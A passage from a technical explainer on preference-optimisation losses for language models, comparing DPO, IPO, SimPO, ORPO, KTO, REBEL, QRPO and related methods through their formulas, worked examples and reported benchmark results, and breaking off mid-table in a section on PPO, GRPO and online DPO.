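|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.76 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.09 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
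| 5 | 0.01 | −1.50 | 0.00 |

At large margins DPO keeps pushing, though more and more weakly. SLiC stops, and IPO pulls the margin back.

Near zero, DPO and IPO almost agree because any smooth curve looks like a parabola close up. For small margins the DPO loss is approximately

log 2 − βh/2 + β²h²/8.

The second term rewards a larger margin, and the third penalizes moving away from the reference model. Apart from its scale and a constant, the expression is the IPO loss with a target of h = 2/β, or τ = β/4. The hinge loss is linear near zero, so SLiC also pushes the margin up at first but lacks the penalty.

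These losses also regularize the policy differently from RLHF's KL penalty. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref) equals the average gradient of half the squared margin, h²/2, over pairs sampled from the current policy. The offline losses average over pairs in the dataset instead, so margins can stay small on those pairs while the policy moves away from the reference on other responses. In a low-dimensional example, reducing the squared margin did not reliably reduce the KL divergence.

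To test how much the choice of loss function f matters, summarisers were trained with six different losses. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled the training data and judged the results. For every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, with peaks of similar height at similar KL divergences. The best β was about 1 for IPO's squared loss and a truncated version of it, and about 10 for most of the others. In a separate test with PaLM 2 as the judge, the losses again performed about equally well. On this task, the choice of β mattered more than the choice of f, so a difference between DPO and IPO at the same β may be due to penalty strength.

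### Allowing for wrong labels

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, keeps the logistic loss but treats every label as possibly wrong. If ε is the assumed share of wrong labels, the loss for a pair is

−(1 − ε) log σ(βh) − ε log σ(−βh).

For a unanimous pair, the cDPO loss is lowest when σ(βh) = 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1 and β = 1, the margin h stops at about 2.2 instead of growing forever. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) lists a gradient for cDPO that changes sign at that point, so training reduces any larger margin, as in IPO.

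Robust DPO, from Ray Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), uses the same ε to correct for flipped labels:

[−(1 − ε) log σ(βh) + ε log σ(−βh)] / (1 − 2ε).

Robust DPO weights its loss so that label errors cancel on average. If a random share ε of labels flips, its expected loss equals the DPO loss on the original labels. Suppose judges prefer a response 80% of the time, and 10% of the labels then flip, so that it wins 74% of the recorded comparisons. At β = 1, DPO's margin is 1.05. Robust DPO recovers 1.39, the margin that matches the original 80% preference, while cDPO lowers the margin to 0.81, below DPO's.

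When the labels are unanimous, the order reverses. Robust DPO has a minus sign where cDPO has a plus, so its loss has no lower limit. With ε = 0.1 and β = 1, it pushes the margin up with a strength of at least 0.125 however large the margin becomes, whereas DPO's push fades to zero. Robust DPO therefore suits data with enough labels to estimate the noise rate, and cDPO is the safer choice when each pair has one label and the policy can fit every label.

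### The two roles of β

When labels are unanimous, DPO's final margin depends on when training stops. Kruzhilov shows that β affects this margin because it scales the gradient of the DPO loss, in addition to setting how strongly DPO penalizes moving away from the reference model. At the start of training, the gradient with respect to the margin is −β/2, so with plain gradient descent, halving β halves the first step.

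To describe the result, he assumes that training on a pair effectively stops when the gradient with respect to the margin falls below some tolerance t. The final margin is then

log(β/t − 1)/β if β > 2t, and zero otherwise.

With t = 0.0006, lowering β moves the policy further from the reference model only until β reaches about 0.0028. The margin rises from 51 at β = 0.1 to 275 at β = 0.01 and peaks at 464 near β = 0.0028. It then falls to about 424 at β = 0.002, and at β = 0.001 the policy does not move.

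Kruzhilov tested this by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, with plain stochastic gradient descent and five random seeds. The KL divergence per token ended at 0.83 for β = 0.002 but only 0.54 for β = 0.01, and at β = 0.0005 the policy barely moved. The initial gradients were proportional to β to within about 2%. The usual default of β = 0.1 is far above the range where this model stops learning. Most practitioners use adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale the steps and hide much of the effect unless β is very small.

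Training curves from DPO runs with different β are hard to compare, because the loss depends only on βh, where h is the margin. A margin of 20 at β = 0.1 and a margin of 2 at β = 1 both give a loss of 0.13, although the first policy has moved much further from the reference model. Kruzhilov proposes a rescaled loss that has the same optimum but an initial gradient that doesn't depend on β. As β approaches zero, the rescaled loss becomes linear in the margin, which removes the weighting that distinguishes DPO from unlikelihood training. Kruzhilov recommends against using that limit as a default.

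### What if there is no reference model?

The simplest way to drop π_ref from the DPO loss is to assume that it gives every response the same probability. The two reference terms then cancel. CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization) uses the resulting loss and adds an SFT term on the chosen response:

−log σ(β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x)) − λ log π(y_w|x).

This saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs. Without the SFT term, the loss still follows from an objective of the RLHF type. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive it by the same steps as DPO from

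E[r(x, y)] + β H(π),

where the entropy H measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. Maximising entropy is the same as minimising the KL divergence from a uniform distribution. What disappears is everything the reference model knew. In the A, B, C example with β = 1, the optimum is now 9%, 24% and 67%, because nothing records that the reference model rarely writes C.

For real text, a uniform distribution is a bad reference model, since nearly all of the 10⁴⁷⁰ possible strings of 100 tokens are gibberish. If β were 1 and all the other strings had a reward of 0, a single good response would need a reward of about 1,080 to get half the probability. If the reference model instead gave that response a probability of 8 × 10⁻³¹, a reward of 69 would be enough. CPO can work only because training starts from a competent model and stays far from the optimum for a uniform reference. The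 SFT term also keeps the policy close to the chosen responses, but not to the other responses the initial model could write.

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) tested CPO alongside other losses. On a base version of Mistral-7B, CPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.8%, compared with 15.1% for DPO. On the instruction-tuned version, CPO had the highest Arena-Hard score of the methods tested, 22.6%.

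### SimPO and length normalisation

CPO's loss compares the responses' total log-probabilities, which fall with every extra token. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and every token has a log-probability of −1. The totals are −200 and −100, so CPO scores the chosen response much lower even though the tokens in both are equally likely. Training can close this gap only by making the chosen response's average token much more likely or the rejected one's much less likely. DPO avoids this at the start of training because it subtracts the reference model's totals, which are then equal to those of the model being trained.

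SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), which Meng and colleagues introduced, divides by length instead. Write a(y) = log π(y|x)/|y| for the average log-probability of a response, where |y| is its number of tokens. The loss is

−log σ(β a(y_w) − β a(y_l) − γ).

The two responses in the example both have an average of −1, so they start with equal scores. Meng and colleagues found that without dividing by length, the model tended to produce longer, worse responses. Normalisation also spreads the gradient over the tokens. Each token in the 200-token response gets half as much weight as one in the 100-token response, according to the formula in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

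The other reason SimPO drops the reference model is that it is not used to generate text. After DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. This is consistent with optimising DPO's objective successfully, since the RLHF optimum can also make the rejected response more likely than the chosen one. SimPO instead aims to make chosen responses more likely per token, regardless of their probability under the reference model.

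The constant γ is the margin by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected response's. Meng and colleagues recommend values between 0.5 and 1.5, with β between 2 and 2.5, and found that too large a γ makes the text worse. They compare γ to IPO's target margin, but IPO reduces a margin that exceeds its target, while SimPO keeps increasing it. With unanimous labels, SimPO's optimal gap is still infinite. With divided labels, γ exaggerates the preference. If a response wins 60% of the time, the optimal reward gap is 0.73 with γ = 1, compared with 0.41 with γ = 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.73 corresponds to winning 68% of the time.

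Meng and colleagues trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard.

Çağatan and Akgün describe SimPO as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with length normalisation and a margin added, and stress that neither addition follows from the derivation. Length normalisation in fact breaks a step of the derivation. Replacing β with β/|y| also divides the unknown term log Z(x) by the length of each response, so the term cancels only when both responses have the same length.

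SimPO has no KL penalty either. Meng and colleagues report that the policy still stays close to the initial model, and credit a small learning rate, varied training data and language models' tendency to retain existing knowledge. Çağatan and Akgün tested whether an entropy bonus could replace the KL penalty in online reinforcement learning, using Pythia models and summaries of Reddit posts. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, models of all three sizes over-optimised whatever the size of the bonus, while training with a KL penalty remained stable. At 10⁻⁷, the 1-billion-parameter model improved, but it did equally well with no bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not improve on its SFT starting point even at 5 × 10⁻⁸. They ran each setting with only one seed, but their results give no evidence that entropy keeps SimPO stable. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that its stability comes from the fixed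 dataset and the target margin.

### ORPO and the odds ratio

ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) combines SFT and preference learning in a single stage. It also uses average log-probabilities, but converts them to odds. Let p(y) = exp(a(y)), a typical token probability for the response. The loss is

−log p(y_w) − λ log σ(log[p(y_w)/(1 − p(y_w))] − log[p(y_l)/(1 − p(y_l))]).

The first term is the SFT loss on the chosen response, averaged over its tokens. The second term decreases as the odds of the chosen response rise relative to those of the rejected one. If their typical token probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, the odds are 1.5 and 1, the difference in log-odds is 0.41, and the second term is 0.51 before multiplying by λ.

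When both probabilities are small, the odds are almost the same as the probabilities. For probabilities of 0.06 and 0.05, the difference is 0.19 in log-odds and 0.18 in log-probability. ORPO's preference term then nearly matches SimPO's loss with β = 1 and γ = 0. *RainbowPO* (2024) proves a bound that connects the two through length normalisation. The two diverge at high probabilities, because the odds grow without limit as the probability approaches 1.

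Of these losses, ORPO has the weakest link to RLHF. Its log-odds term isn't derived from an objective with a reward and a KL penalty, and no term measures distance from an initial model. Instead, the SFT term constrains the model by training it to imitate the chosen responses, so the result depends heavily on how good those responses are. In tests by Meng and colleagues on the base version of Mistral-7B, ORPO came close to DPO, with a length-controlled win rate of 14.7% compared with DPO's 15.1%.

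### Are all these methods instances of ΨPO?

In a January 2026 survey, Raheja and Pochhi claim that DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO, ORPO and GRPO are all special cases of ΨPO, but they redefine Ψ to do so. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues apply Ψ to win probabilities inside an objective, whereas the survey defines it as a convex loss on βh, the form GPO uses. The survey gives a Ψ only for DPO, IPO and SLiC.

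The losses of SimPO, ORPO, KTO and GRPO can't be written as Ψ(h) for any Ψ. At the start of training, h = 0 for every pair, so any loss of the form Ψ(h) has the same value on all of them. SimPO's and ORPO's losses already differ from pair to pair at this point, because they depend on the probability the policy assigns to each response. KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad, and GRPO, which uses scores for groups of fresh samples, don't have a loss on pairs.

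The claim partly holds if the reference distribution is uniform. CPO's preference term is then an instance of the survey's formula, and SimPO's loss would be too if it didn't divide by length. The SFT terms in CPO and ORPO still fall outside the formula. The survey also suggests, more loosely, that methods differ in their preference model, regularisation and data. This is a useful way to sort them, but it doesn't mean they optimise the same objective.

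In the table below, s is the log-probability of a response, a is s divided by the number of tokens in the response, and o is the log-odds that ORPO uses. The subscripts w and l mark the chosen and rejected responses.

| Method | Loss on one pair | Reference model? | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βh) | Yes | Bradley-Terry reward minus β KL |
| cDPO | −(1 − ε) log σ(βh) − ε log σ(−βh) | Yes | As DPO, with preferences shrunk towards 50% |
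| Robust DPO | [−(1 − ε) log σ(βh) + ε log σ(−βh)]/(1 − 2ε) | Yes | As DPO, for the labels before random flips |
| IPO | (h − 1/(2τ))² | Yes | Average win probability minus τ KL |
| SLiC, GPO version | max(0, 1 − βh) | Yes | Reward fitted with a hinge loss, minus β KL |
| SLiC, original | max(0, δ − s_w + s_l) − λs_w | No | A lead of δ for the chosen response, plus SFT |
| CPO | −log σ(βs_w − βs_l) − λs_w | No | Bradley-Terry reward plus β times entropy, combined with SFT |
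| SimPO | −log σ(βa_w − βa_l − γ) | No | A per-token lead for the chosen response; matches reward plus entropy only for equal lengths and γ = 0 |
| ORPO | −a_w − λ log σ(o_w − o_l) | No | SFT plus higher odds for the chosen response |

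## Which methods can learn from ratings or scores instead of pairs?

DPO and the other losses on preference pairs use only which response in each pair won. If a judge scores two responses 7 and 5, they get the same label as they would with scores of 10 and 1, or 2 and 1.9. The label doesn't record how much better the winner was or whether it was good.

Many preference labels on the same pair would recover the size of the quality gap between the responses, but no number of labels would show whether both were good. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, point out that it makes sense to imitate both responses if both are good and to avoid both if both are bad.

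Under the formula for the RLHF optimum, a response is "good", and should become more likely, only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x), a kind of average of the rewards of the reference model's responses that gives more weight to high rewards. In the A, B, C example with β = 1, this threshold is 0.77, so B and C, with rewards of 1 and 2, should both gain probability. A comparison of B with C shows only that their log-ratios should differ by 1, not that both responses should become more likely.

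### Good or bad labels: KTO

The easiest feedback to collect is a thumbs up or down on a single response. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training loss for such data, called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. It draws on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value uncertain outcomes. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, become less sensitive to changes further from that point, and feel losses more strongly than gains. With the theory's typical parameters, gaining $100 has a value of about 58 and losing $100 has a value of about −129.

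KTO treats the log-ratio of a response as the outcome. Let

u = β(log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − z₀),

where z₀ is the reference point. The loss is λ_D(1 − σ(u)) for a good ("desirable") response and λ_U(1 − σ(−u)) for a bad one. Suppose β = 0.1, z₀ = 3 and both weights are 1. If a response has a log-ratio of 13, then u = 1, and the loss is 0.27 if the label is good and 0.73 if it is bad.

In theory, z₀ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. Measuring it would require sampling from the policy, so KTO uses a rough estimate. It pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues don't use each prompt's own response because people often picked those responses for being unusually good or bad. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased.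 No gradient flows through z₀, so it only moves the point at which the loss is most sensitive and doesn't act as a KL penalty.

The weights λ_D on good examples and λ_U on bad ones correct for unbalanced data. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting them so that the total weight on good examples is 1 to 1.5 times the total weight on bad ones. With ten bad examples for every good one and λ_U = 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 15.

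KTO's optimum is not the RLHF policy. Suppose a share p of judges call a response good. Up to a constant, its expected loss is

σ(u) · (λ_U(1 − p) − λ_D p).

With equal weights, training pushes a response's log-ratio up if more than half of judges like the response and down if fewer than half do, however far the log-ratio has already moved. Responses liked by 51% and 99% of judges are therefore both pushed up, and the push doesn't stop at any finite log-ratio. Setting the weights to λ_D = 1.5 and λ_U = 1 only lowers the threshold to 40%.

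KTO's push on a response fades as u moves away from 0, and at u = 5 or u = −5 it is less than 3% as strong as at u = 0. DPO, in contrast, pushes hardest on the pairs that the policy ranks most wrongly. KTO therefore tends to ignore mislabelled examples, but it can also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes through the data if the model underfits.

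The KTO paper also proves that when judges disagree about two responses, DPO's optimum can favour the minority's choice, while a KTO update favours the majority's. The RLHF optimum can also favour the minority's choice, as it does with B and C in the A, B, C example, so the result is an argument against the objective that DPO and RLHF share more than against DPO.

### How well does KTO work?

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters on three public preference datasets. For KTO, they treated the preferred response in each pair as a good example and the other as a bad one, an assumption they call naive. GPT-4 compared the models' outputs with the responses that would have served as SFT targets. After SFT, KTO roughly matched or beat DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on the Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters,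 but there was no significant difference on the Pythia models.

KTO's examples in these tests came from pairs, which might have favoured it. But KTO still beat DPO when the team discarded 90% of the good examples for Llama-7B and raised λ_D to 13.3. On the OpenAssistant dataset, the team kept only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. The resulting Mistral-7B model won 63.1% of comparisons with the SFT targets, against 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error are nearly four points each, so this is stronger evidence that KTO works without pairs than that it is better than DPO.

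KTO's largest lead over DPO was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where a version of Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback scored 53.5% with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. KTO did less well in other comparisons, including one by Meng and colleagues in which it was weaker than DPO and SimPO on chat benchmarks.

KTO takes its reference point and a curve that flattens on both sides from prospect theory, and both features helped in the GSM8K tests. Removing the reference point, z₀, lowered the score by 4 points. Replacing the curve with log σ(u), which has a finite optimum when judges disagree, lowered it by 11. But these results don't show that KTO works because it models human judgement. GSM8K measures whether the final answer is right, not whether people prefer the response. The default weights include no loss aversion, and the recommended range gives good examples at least as much total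 weight as bad ones, whereas Kahneman and Tversky found that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that a value function for monetary gambles is almost certainly different from how people perceive the quality of text.

### Fitting the gap between two scores

If each response in a pair has a numerical score s, the policy can learn the gap directly. Distilled DPO, the method from Fisch and colleagues that trains on a reward model's scores, uses the loss

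(βh − (s₁ − s₂))²,

where h is the log-ratio margin between the two responses. The target for βh depends on the scores, whereas DPO with a single label always has the same target:

| Scores | Target for βh, DPO | Target for βh, Distilled DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 5 | infinite | 2 |
| 10 and 1 | infinite | 9 |
| 2 and 1.9 | infinite | 0.1 |
| 3 and 1 | infinite | 2 |

For scores of 7 and 5, DPO still pushes βh up when it is already at 2, though with a weight of only 0.12. Distilled DPO stops at 2 and pushes βh back down if it goes higher. The first and last rows have the same target, so this loss recovers how far apart the scores are but not how high they are.

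The optimum is the RLHF policy for the scores used, if the policy class contains it and the pairs connect all the responses. Training on the scores requires no Bradley-Terry assumption, but the scale of the scores matters. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by ten. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 2 would mean that the higher-scored response wins 88% of the time. If judges choose it only 73% of the time, DPO with many labels would settle at a gap of 1.

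*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same regression in repeated rounds. In each round, the policy writes new responses, a reward model scores them, and the log-ratios in the loss compare the new policy with the previous round's policy. REBEL needs neither PPO's critic nor its clipping. If every regression is exact, one round at β = 1 turns the reference model in the A, B, C example into the RLHF optimum, with 34% on C. A second round reweights the probabilities by exp(r) again and gives C 66%, which is the RLHF optimum for β = 0.5. REBEL's penalty therefore weakens with every round unless the reward itself penalizes distance from the original reference model.

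Regressions are never exact, so Gao and colleagues also prove a guarantee for imperfect ones. After T rounds, the best policy found falls short of the reward of any comparison policy by at most an amount of order

√(1/T) + √(Cε).

Here ε is the mean squared error of the regressions. One response in each pair is drawn from a given distribution, and C is the largest ratio of the comparison policy's probability for a response to that distribution's probability for the same response. With C = 10 and ε = 0.001, the second term is 0.1, ignoring constants. The guarantee covers only reward, without a KL penalty.

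REBEL's summarisation experiment isolates fairly well the value of knowing the size of the gap between two scores. Iterative DPO used the same procedure as REBEL but converted the reward model's scores to labels showing which response scored higher. With a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, REBEL won 55.1% of comparisons with human summaries and iterative DPO won 47.2%. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, they won 70.2% and 63.1%. The two methods had similar KL divergences at each size. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one round of REBEL beat DPO trained on the same responses by 48.3% to 44.9% in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, but their ordinary win rates were almost equal.

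### Where do the scores come from?

Human ratings can add information that the preference labels lack. A reward model trained on the same labels can't, but its scores may still help because it fits the labels differently. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) trained a policy and a separate reward model on randomly flipped labels. The policy, trained with DPO, could memorise them all, while the reward model's accuracy stayed at chance. A reward model that can't memorise labelling errors should pass fewer of them on to a policy trained on its scores.

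The paper that introduces DP3O compares several methods on Pythia-2.8B, with a larger reward model as the true judge. DP3O replaces DPO's hard label with a weighted average of that label and the learned reward model's predicted win probability. With all the weight on the prediction, a score gap of 2 becomes a target probability of 88%, and the best βh is again 2. With equal weights on the label and the prediction, the best βh is 2.76.

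| Labels flipped | DPO | Distilled DPO | DP3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 55.3% | 59.6% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 37.8% | 39.9% |

The figures are win rates averaged over two sets of opponents. Distilled DPO's advantage over DPO is small with clean labels, clear at 30% noise, and gone at 45%, where the reward model can learn little from the labels. Distilled DPO took 1.54 hours to train, compared with 0.92 for DPO. To protect against bad scores, Fisch and colleagues also suggest training on several plausible reward models and maximising the improvement under the least favourable one.

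### Combining ratings with labels

Viano and colleagues use ratings in addition to labels. Their first method, RDPO (Ratings DPO, unrelated to Robust DPO), adds the ratings to the reward in the RLHF objective and then repeats DPO's derivation. With Δ for the rating gap between the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is

−log σ(βh − (β/β₁)Δ).

A smaller β₁ gives the ratings more influence. With β = β₁ = 0.1, the paper's usual setting, and ratings of 7 and 5, the pair starts with a weight of 0.88 instead of DPO's 0.5. If 88% of judges also choose the first response, the best βh is 4, because the labels and the ratings each contribute 2. RDPO's optimum is therefore the RLHF policy for the combined reward. If the ratings equal the true reward, this is ordinary RLHF with β halved to 0.05.

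Their second method, RIPO, replaces the logistic loss in RDPO with a squared one, as IPO does. The third, ML-RDPO, treats each rating gap as a noisy measurement of the true reward gap, with variance V. Its loss is the sum of the DPO loss and a weighted Distilled DPO loss:

−log σ(βh) + (Δ − βh)²/(2V).

For a single label and ratings of 7 and 5, the best βh is 2.11 when V = 1. With unlimited data, the optimum is the RLHF policy if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the ratings are correct on average and on the same scale. ML-RDPO can also use pairs without ratings by dropping the second term, whereas RDPO needs a rating gap for every pair.

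The proved gain comes from large reward gaps. If one response is 10 points better than another, it loses about once in 22,000 comparisons, so labels can hardly distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 12. A rating can show the difference directly. If rewards range up to R, the error bounds for methods that use only labels grow exponentially with R. The bound for ML-RDPO contains the smaller of e^R R² and R² + V. For R = 10 and V = 1, these are 2.2 million and 101.

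Viano and colleagues assume that the policy class contains the optimal policy for every reward in the allowed range and that the data cover every policy in the class. For ML-RDPO, they also assume that the label and rating are independent given the responses. This last assumption fails if a dataset marks the higher-rated response as chosen. RDPO has a guarantee of the same order as DPO's even with bad ratings, but only if β₁ suits the ratings' error, and practitioners rarely know that error.

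In tests on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two benchmarks, RDPO came first in three of six comparisons and second or third in the rest. When the ratings were swapped in up to 30% of pairs, RDPO's performance barely fell with β₁ = 1/10 but quickly got worse with β₁ = 1/40. ML-RDPO beat DPO even when half the ratings were missing. ML-RDPO's advantage over Distilled DPO is harder to interpret. The experiments used V = 1/100, which makes the rating term's initial push 400 times as strong as the label's for ratings of 7 and 5. The two methods therefore had almost the same target, but Distilled DPO ran at a tenth of ML-RDPO's learning rate.

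### Learning from one score at a time: QRPO

A single score s also gives a training target, since the formula for π* implies that β times the log-ratio should equal s − β log Z(x). But Z(x) cancels only when two responses to the same prompt are compared, and estimating it from samples is infeasible in typical cases. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate that with β = 0.1 and normally distributed rewards, a usable estimate would need about 10⁴⁰ samples, because Z(x) depends mainly on responses with rewards about ten standard deviations above the mean, which almost never appear. DRO, an earlier method, trains a second network to predict β log Z(x).

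QRPO removes the problem by changing the reward. It replaces each score with its quantile q, the share of the reference model's responses to that prompt that score no higher. If there are no ties, the quantiles of the reference model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores looked like. The sum then becomes a simple integral:

Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

The loss for one response is

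(q − β log Z − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))².

With β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77, which matches the earlier example only by coincidence. A response should therefore gain probability only if it is in roughly the top 23% of what the reference model writes. On a hard prompt, a score of 7 might have a quantile of 0.95 and a score of 5 a quantile of 0.80. QRPO then makes the first response 6 times as likely as under the reference model, and the second 1.4 times as likely. On an easy prompt, the same scores might have quantiles of 0.40 and 0.10. Both responses should then become much rarer, the first by a factor of 40.

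QRPO has the same optimal policy as RLHF with the score quantiles as rewards instead of the original scores. This policy resembles one that samples 1/β + 1 responses and keeps the best, which means 11 responses at β = 0.1. Because QRPO uses only the ranks of the scores, it retains whether a response was good for its prompt but discards how far apart two scores were.

Estimating a quantile requires scored samples from the reference model, and Matrenok and colleagues generated between 1 and 20 per prompt before training. With one sample, the estimated quantile q can only be 0 or 1, depending on whether the response beat that sample. One sample was enough when a stronger model had written the training responses, but more samples improved the results when the reference model had written them.

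Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods and used the same reward model for all labels and scores. On UltraFeedback, their Llama model reached a length-controlled win rate of 49.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with QRPO, 47.0% with SimPO and about 39% with DPO and REBEL. With Mistral-7B, QRPO, SimPO and DPO all scored 38.8%. On LeetCode programming problems, where the score was the share of tests passed, QRPO solved 32.7%, DPO 30.2% and REBEL 26.1%. REBEL used score gaps but did no better than DPO in any of these comparisons, so keeping more of the signal doesn't guarantee a better policy. (These REBEL runs were offline, with a single round.)

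Training on scores can preserve a reward model's correction for length bias that is lost when training on preference labels. The reward model in these experiments had been trained to resist that bias. The implicit rewards of the QRPO and REBEL policies, which learned from its scores, showed little relation to length, while those of the DPO and SimPO policies, which learned only from preference labels, rose with length.

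### Full rankings

The version of DPO for rankings of K responses uses the Plackett-Luce model, which assumes that a judge picks the best response first, then the best of those left, and so on, each time with probability proportional to exp(r). For A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the order C, B, A has probability 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. Replacing each reward with the implicit reward r̂ gives the loss

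−Σ log(exp(r̂_k) / (exp(r̂_k) + … + exp(r̂_K))), summed over positions k from 1 to K.

With two responses, the Plackett-Luce ranking loss is the ordinary DPO loss. Its optimum is the RLHF policy if rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and DPO's other conditions hold. But the model assumes that adding an option doesn't change the odds between existing ones. Suppose judges are evenly split between a formal and a casual answer. If a near-copy of the formal answer is added, the model predicts that the casual one will rank first only a third of the time, although half the judges may still prefer it.

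A ranking gives more comparisons than a pair but still omits the sizes of the gaps, so fitting a single ranking pushes the margins toward infinity, as fitting a single label does in DPO. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) applies the ranking loss to ranked chains of generated video captions. *Mult-DPO* (2026) considers recommender systems, where the data often show only which items a user liked and which they didn't. The likelihood must then sum the probabilities of all orders that put the liked items first. With three liked items and five others, there are 720 such orders.

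### What each method needs, and what errors do

| Method | Data required | Cost of collecting it | Effect of wrong labels or scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | Single responses marked good or bad | Lowest; users' approval or disapproval is enough | Fades for labels that strongly contradict the policy; a wrong majority reverses the push |
| Distilled DPO | Pairs with a score for each response | A reward model scores a fixed dataset once | Policy learns wrong gaps too; random errors partly average out, systematic ones remain |
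| REBEL | A scorer for new responses | New samples and scores in every round | As Distilled DPO, and later rounds can amplify the errors |
| RDPO | Pairs with a label and a rating gap | Ratings for every pair, on top of labels | Shifts the margin; a larger β₁ limits the shift |
| ML-RDPO | Pairs with labels, some with ratings | Labels plus as many ratings as affordable | A larger V gives the labels more influence |
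| QRPO | Scored single responses and scored reference samples | 1 to 20 extra samples per prompt in the experiments | Extreme scores have limited effect, but a wrong rank gives a wrong target |
| Plackett-Luce DPO | Rankings of several responses | Judges must order a whole list | One misplaced response distorts several choices at once |

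## How are PPO, GRPO and online DPO related?

PPO, GRPO and online DPO all sample new responses from the policy during training, evaluate them, and make the better ones more likely. When GRPO and online DPO each use two new responses to one prompt, their first updates can point in exactly the same direction. After that, they differ in how strongly they raise or lower each response's probability and in how they keep the policy close to the reference model.

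### The policy gradient

PPO and GRPO are policy gradient methods. The gradient of a policy's expected reward is

E[(r(x, y) − b) ∇log π(y|x)], with y drawn from π.

Following it means sampling a response, comparing its reward with a baseline b, and changing the response's log-probability in proportion to the difference. In the A, B, C example, the reference model's average reward is 0.5. With that as the baseline, the difference is −0.5 for a sampled A, +0.5 for B and +1.5 for C.

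The baseline b can be any number that doesn't depend on the sampled response. A policy's probabilities always sum to 1, so ∇log π(y|x) averages to zero over the policy's own samples. Subtracting b therefore doesn't change the average update, but it does change how noisy the updates are. If the rewards were 100, 101 and 102, training without a baseline would strongly push up the probability of every sampled response, even A, and A would become less likely only when the updates were averaged over many samples.

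For the full RLHF objective, r(x, y) becomes r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). At the start of training the logarithm is zero for every response, so the KL penalty doesn't change the first update.

### What each method samples and stores

PPO's baseline is the critic's prediction of the final reward from the text so far. PPO also reuses each batch of responses for several updates. It corrects for changes in the policy since the responses were generated by multiplying each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its old one. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. If a token had a probability of 10% when it was generated, a positive advantage stops raising the probability once it passes 12%, and a negative advantage stops lowering it once it falls below 8%.

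Leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO) needs no critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt, and each response's baseline is the average reward of the others. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Best-of-n finetuning samples n responses, keeps the one with the highest score, and applies the SFT loss to it.

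Online DPO samples two responses, asks a judge which is better, and takes one step on the DPO loss. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) describes online and iterative DPO as one algorithm with different batch sizes, using a single training batch of prompts for online DPO and the whole set for iterative DPO.

| Method | Fresh responses per prompt | Feedback | Kept besides the policy |
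|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | One or more | A score for each | Reference model, scorer, critic |
| RLOO | Two or more | A score for each | Reference model, scorer |
| GRPO | A group of two or more | A score for each | Reference model, scorer |
| Best-of-n finetuning | n, of which it trains on one | A score for each | Scorer |
| Online DPO | Two | Which one is better | Reference model, judge |

The scorer can be a reward model or, for mathematics and code, a program that checks the answer. Su and colleagues arrange such methods by the reward information their losses require. PPO requires the reward itself, regressions such as REBEL's require only the difference between two rewards, and DPO requires only a preference label.

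The methods also push in different proportions. Suppose four responses to a prompt score 10, 6, 5 and 3, and the higher score always wins a comparison. The first update then pushes on their log-probabilities as follows, leaving out each method's overall step size:

| Score | RLOO | GRPO | Best-of-4 finetuning | DPO on all six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.33 | 1.57 | 1 | 3 |
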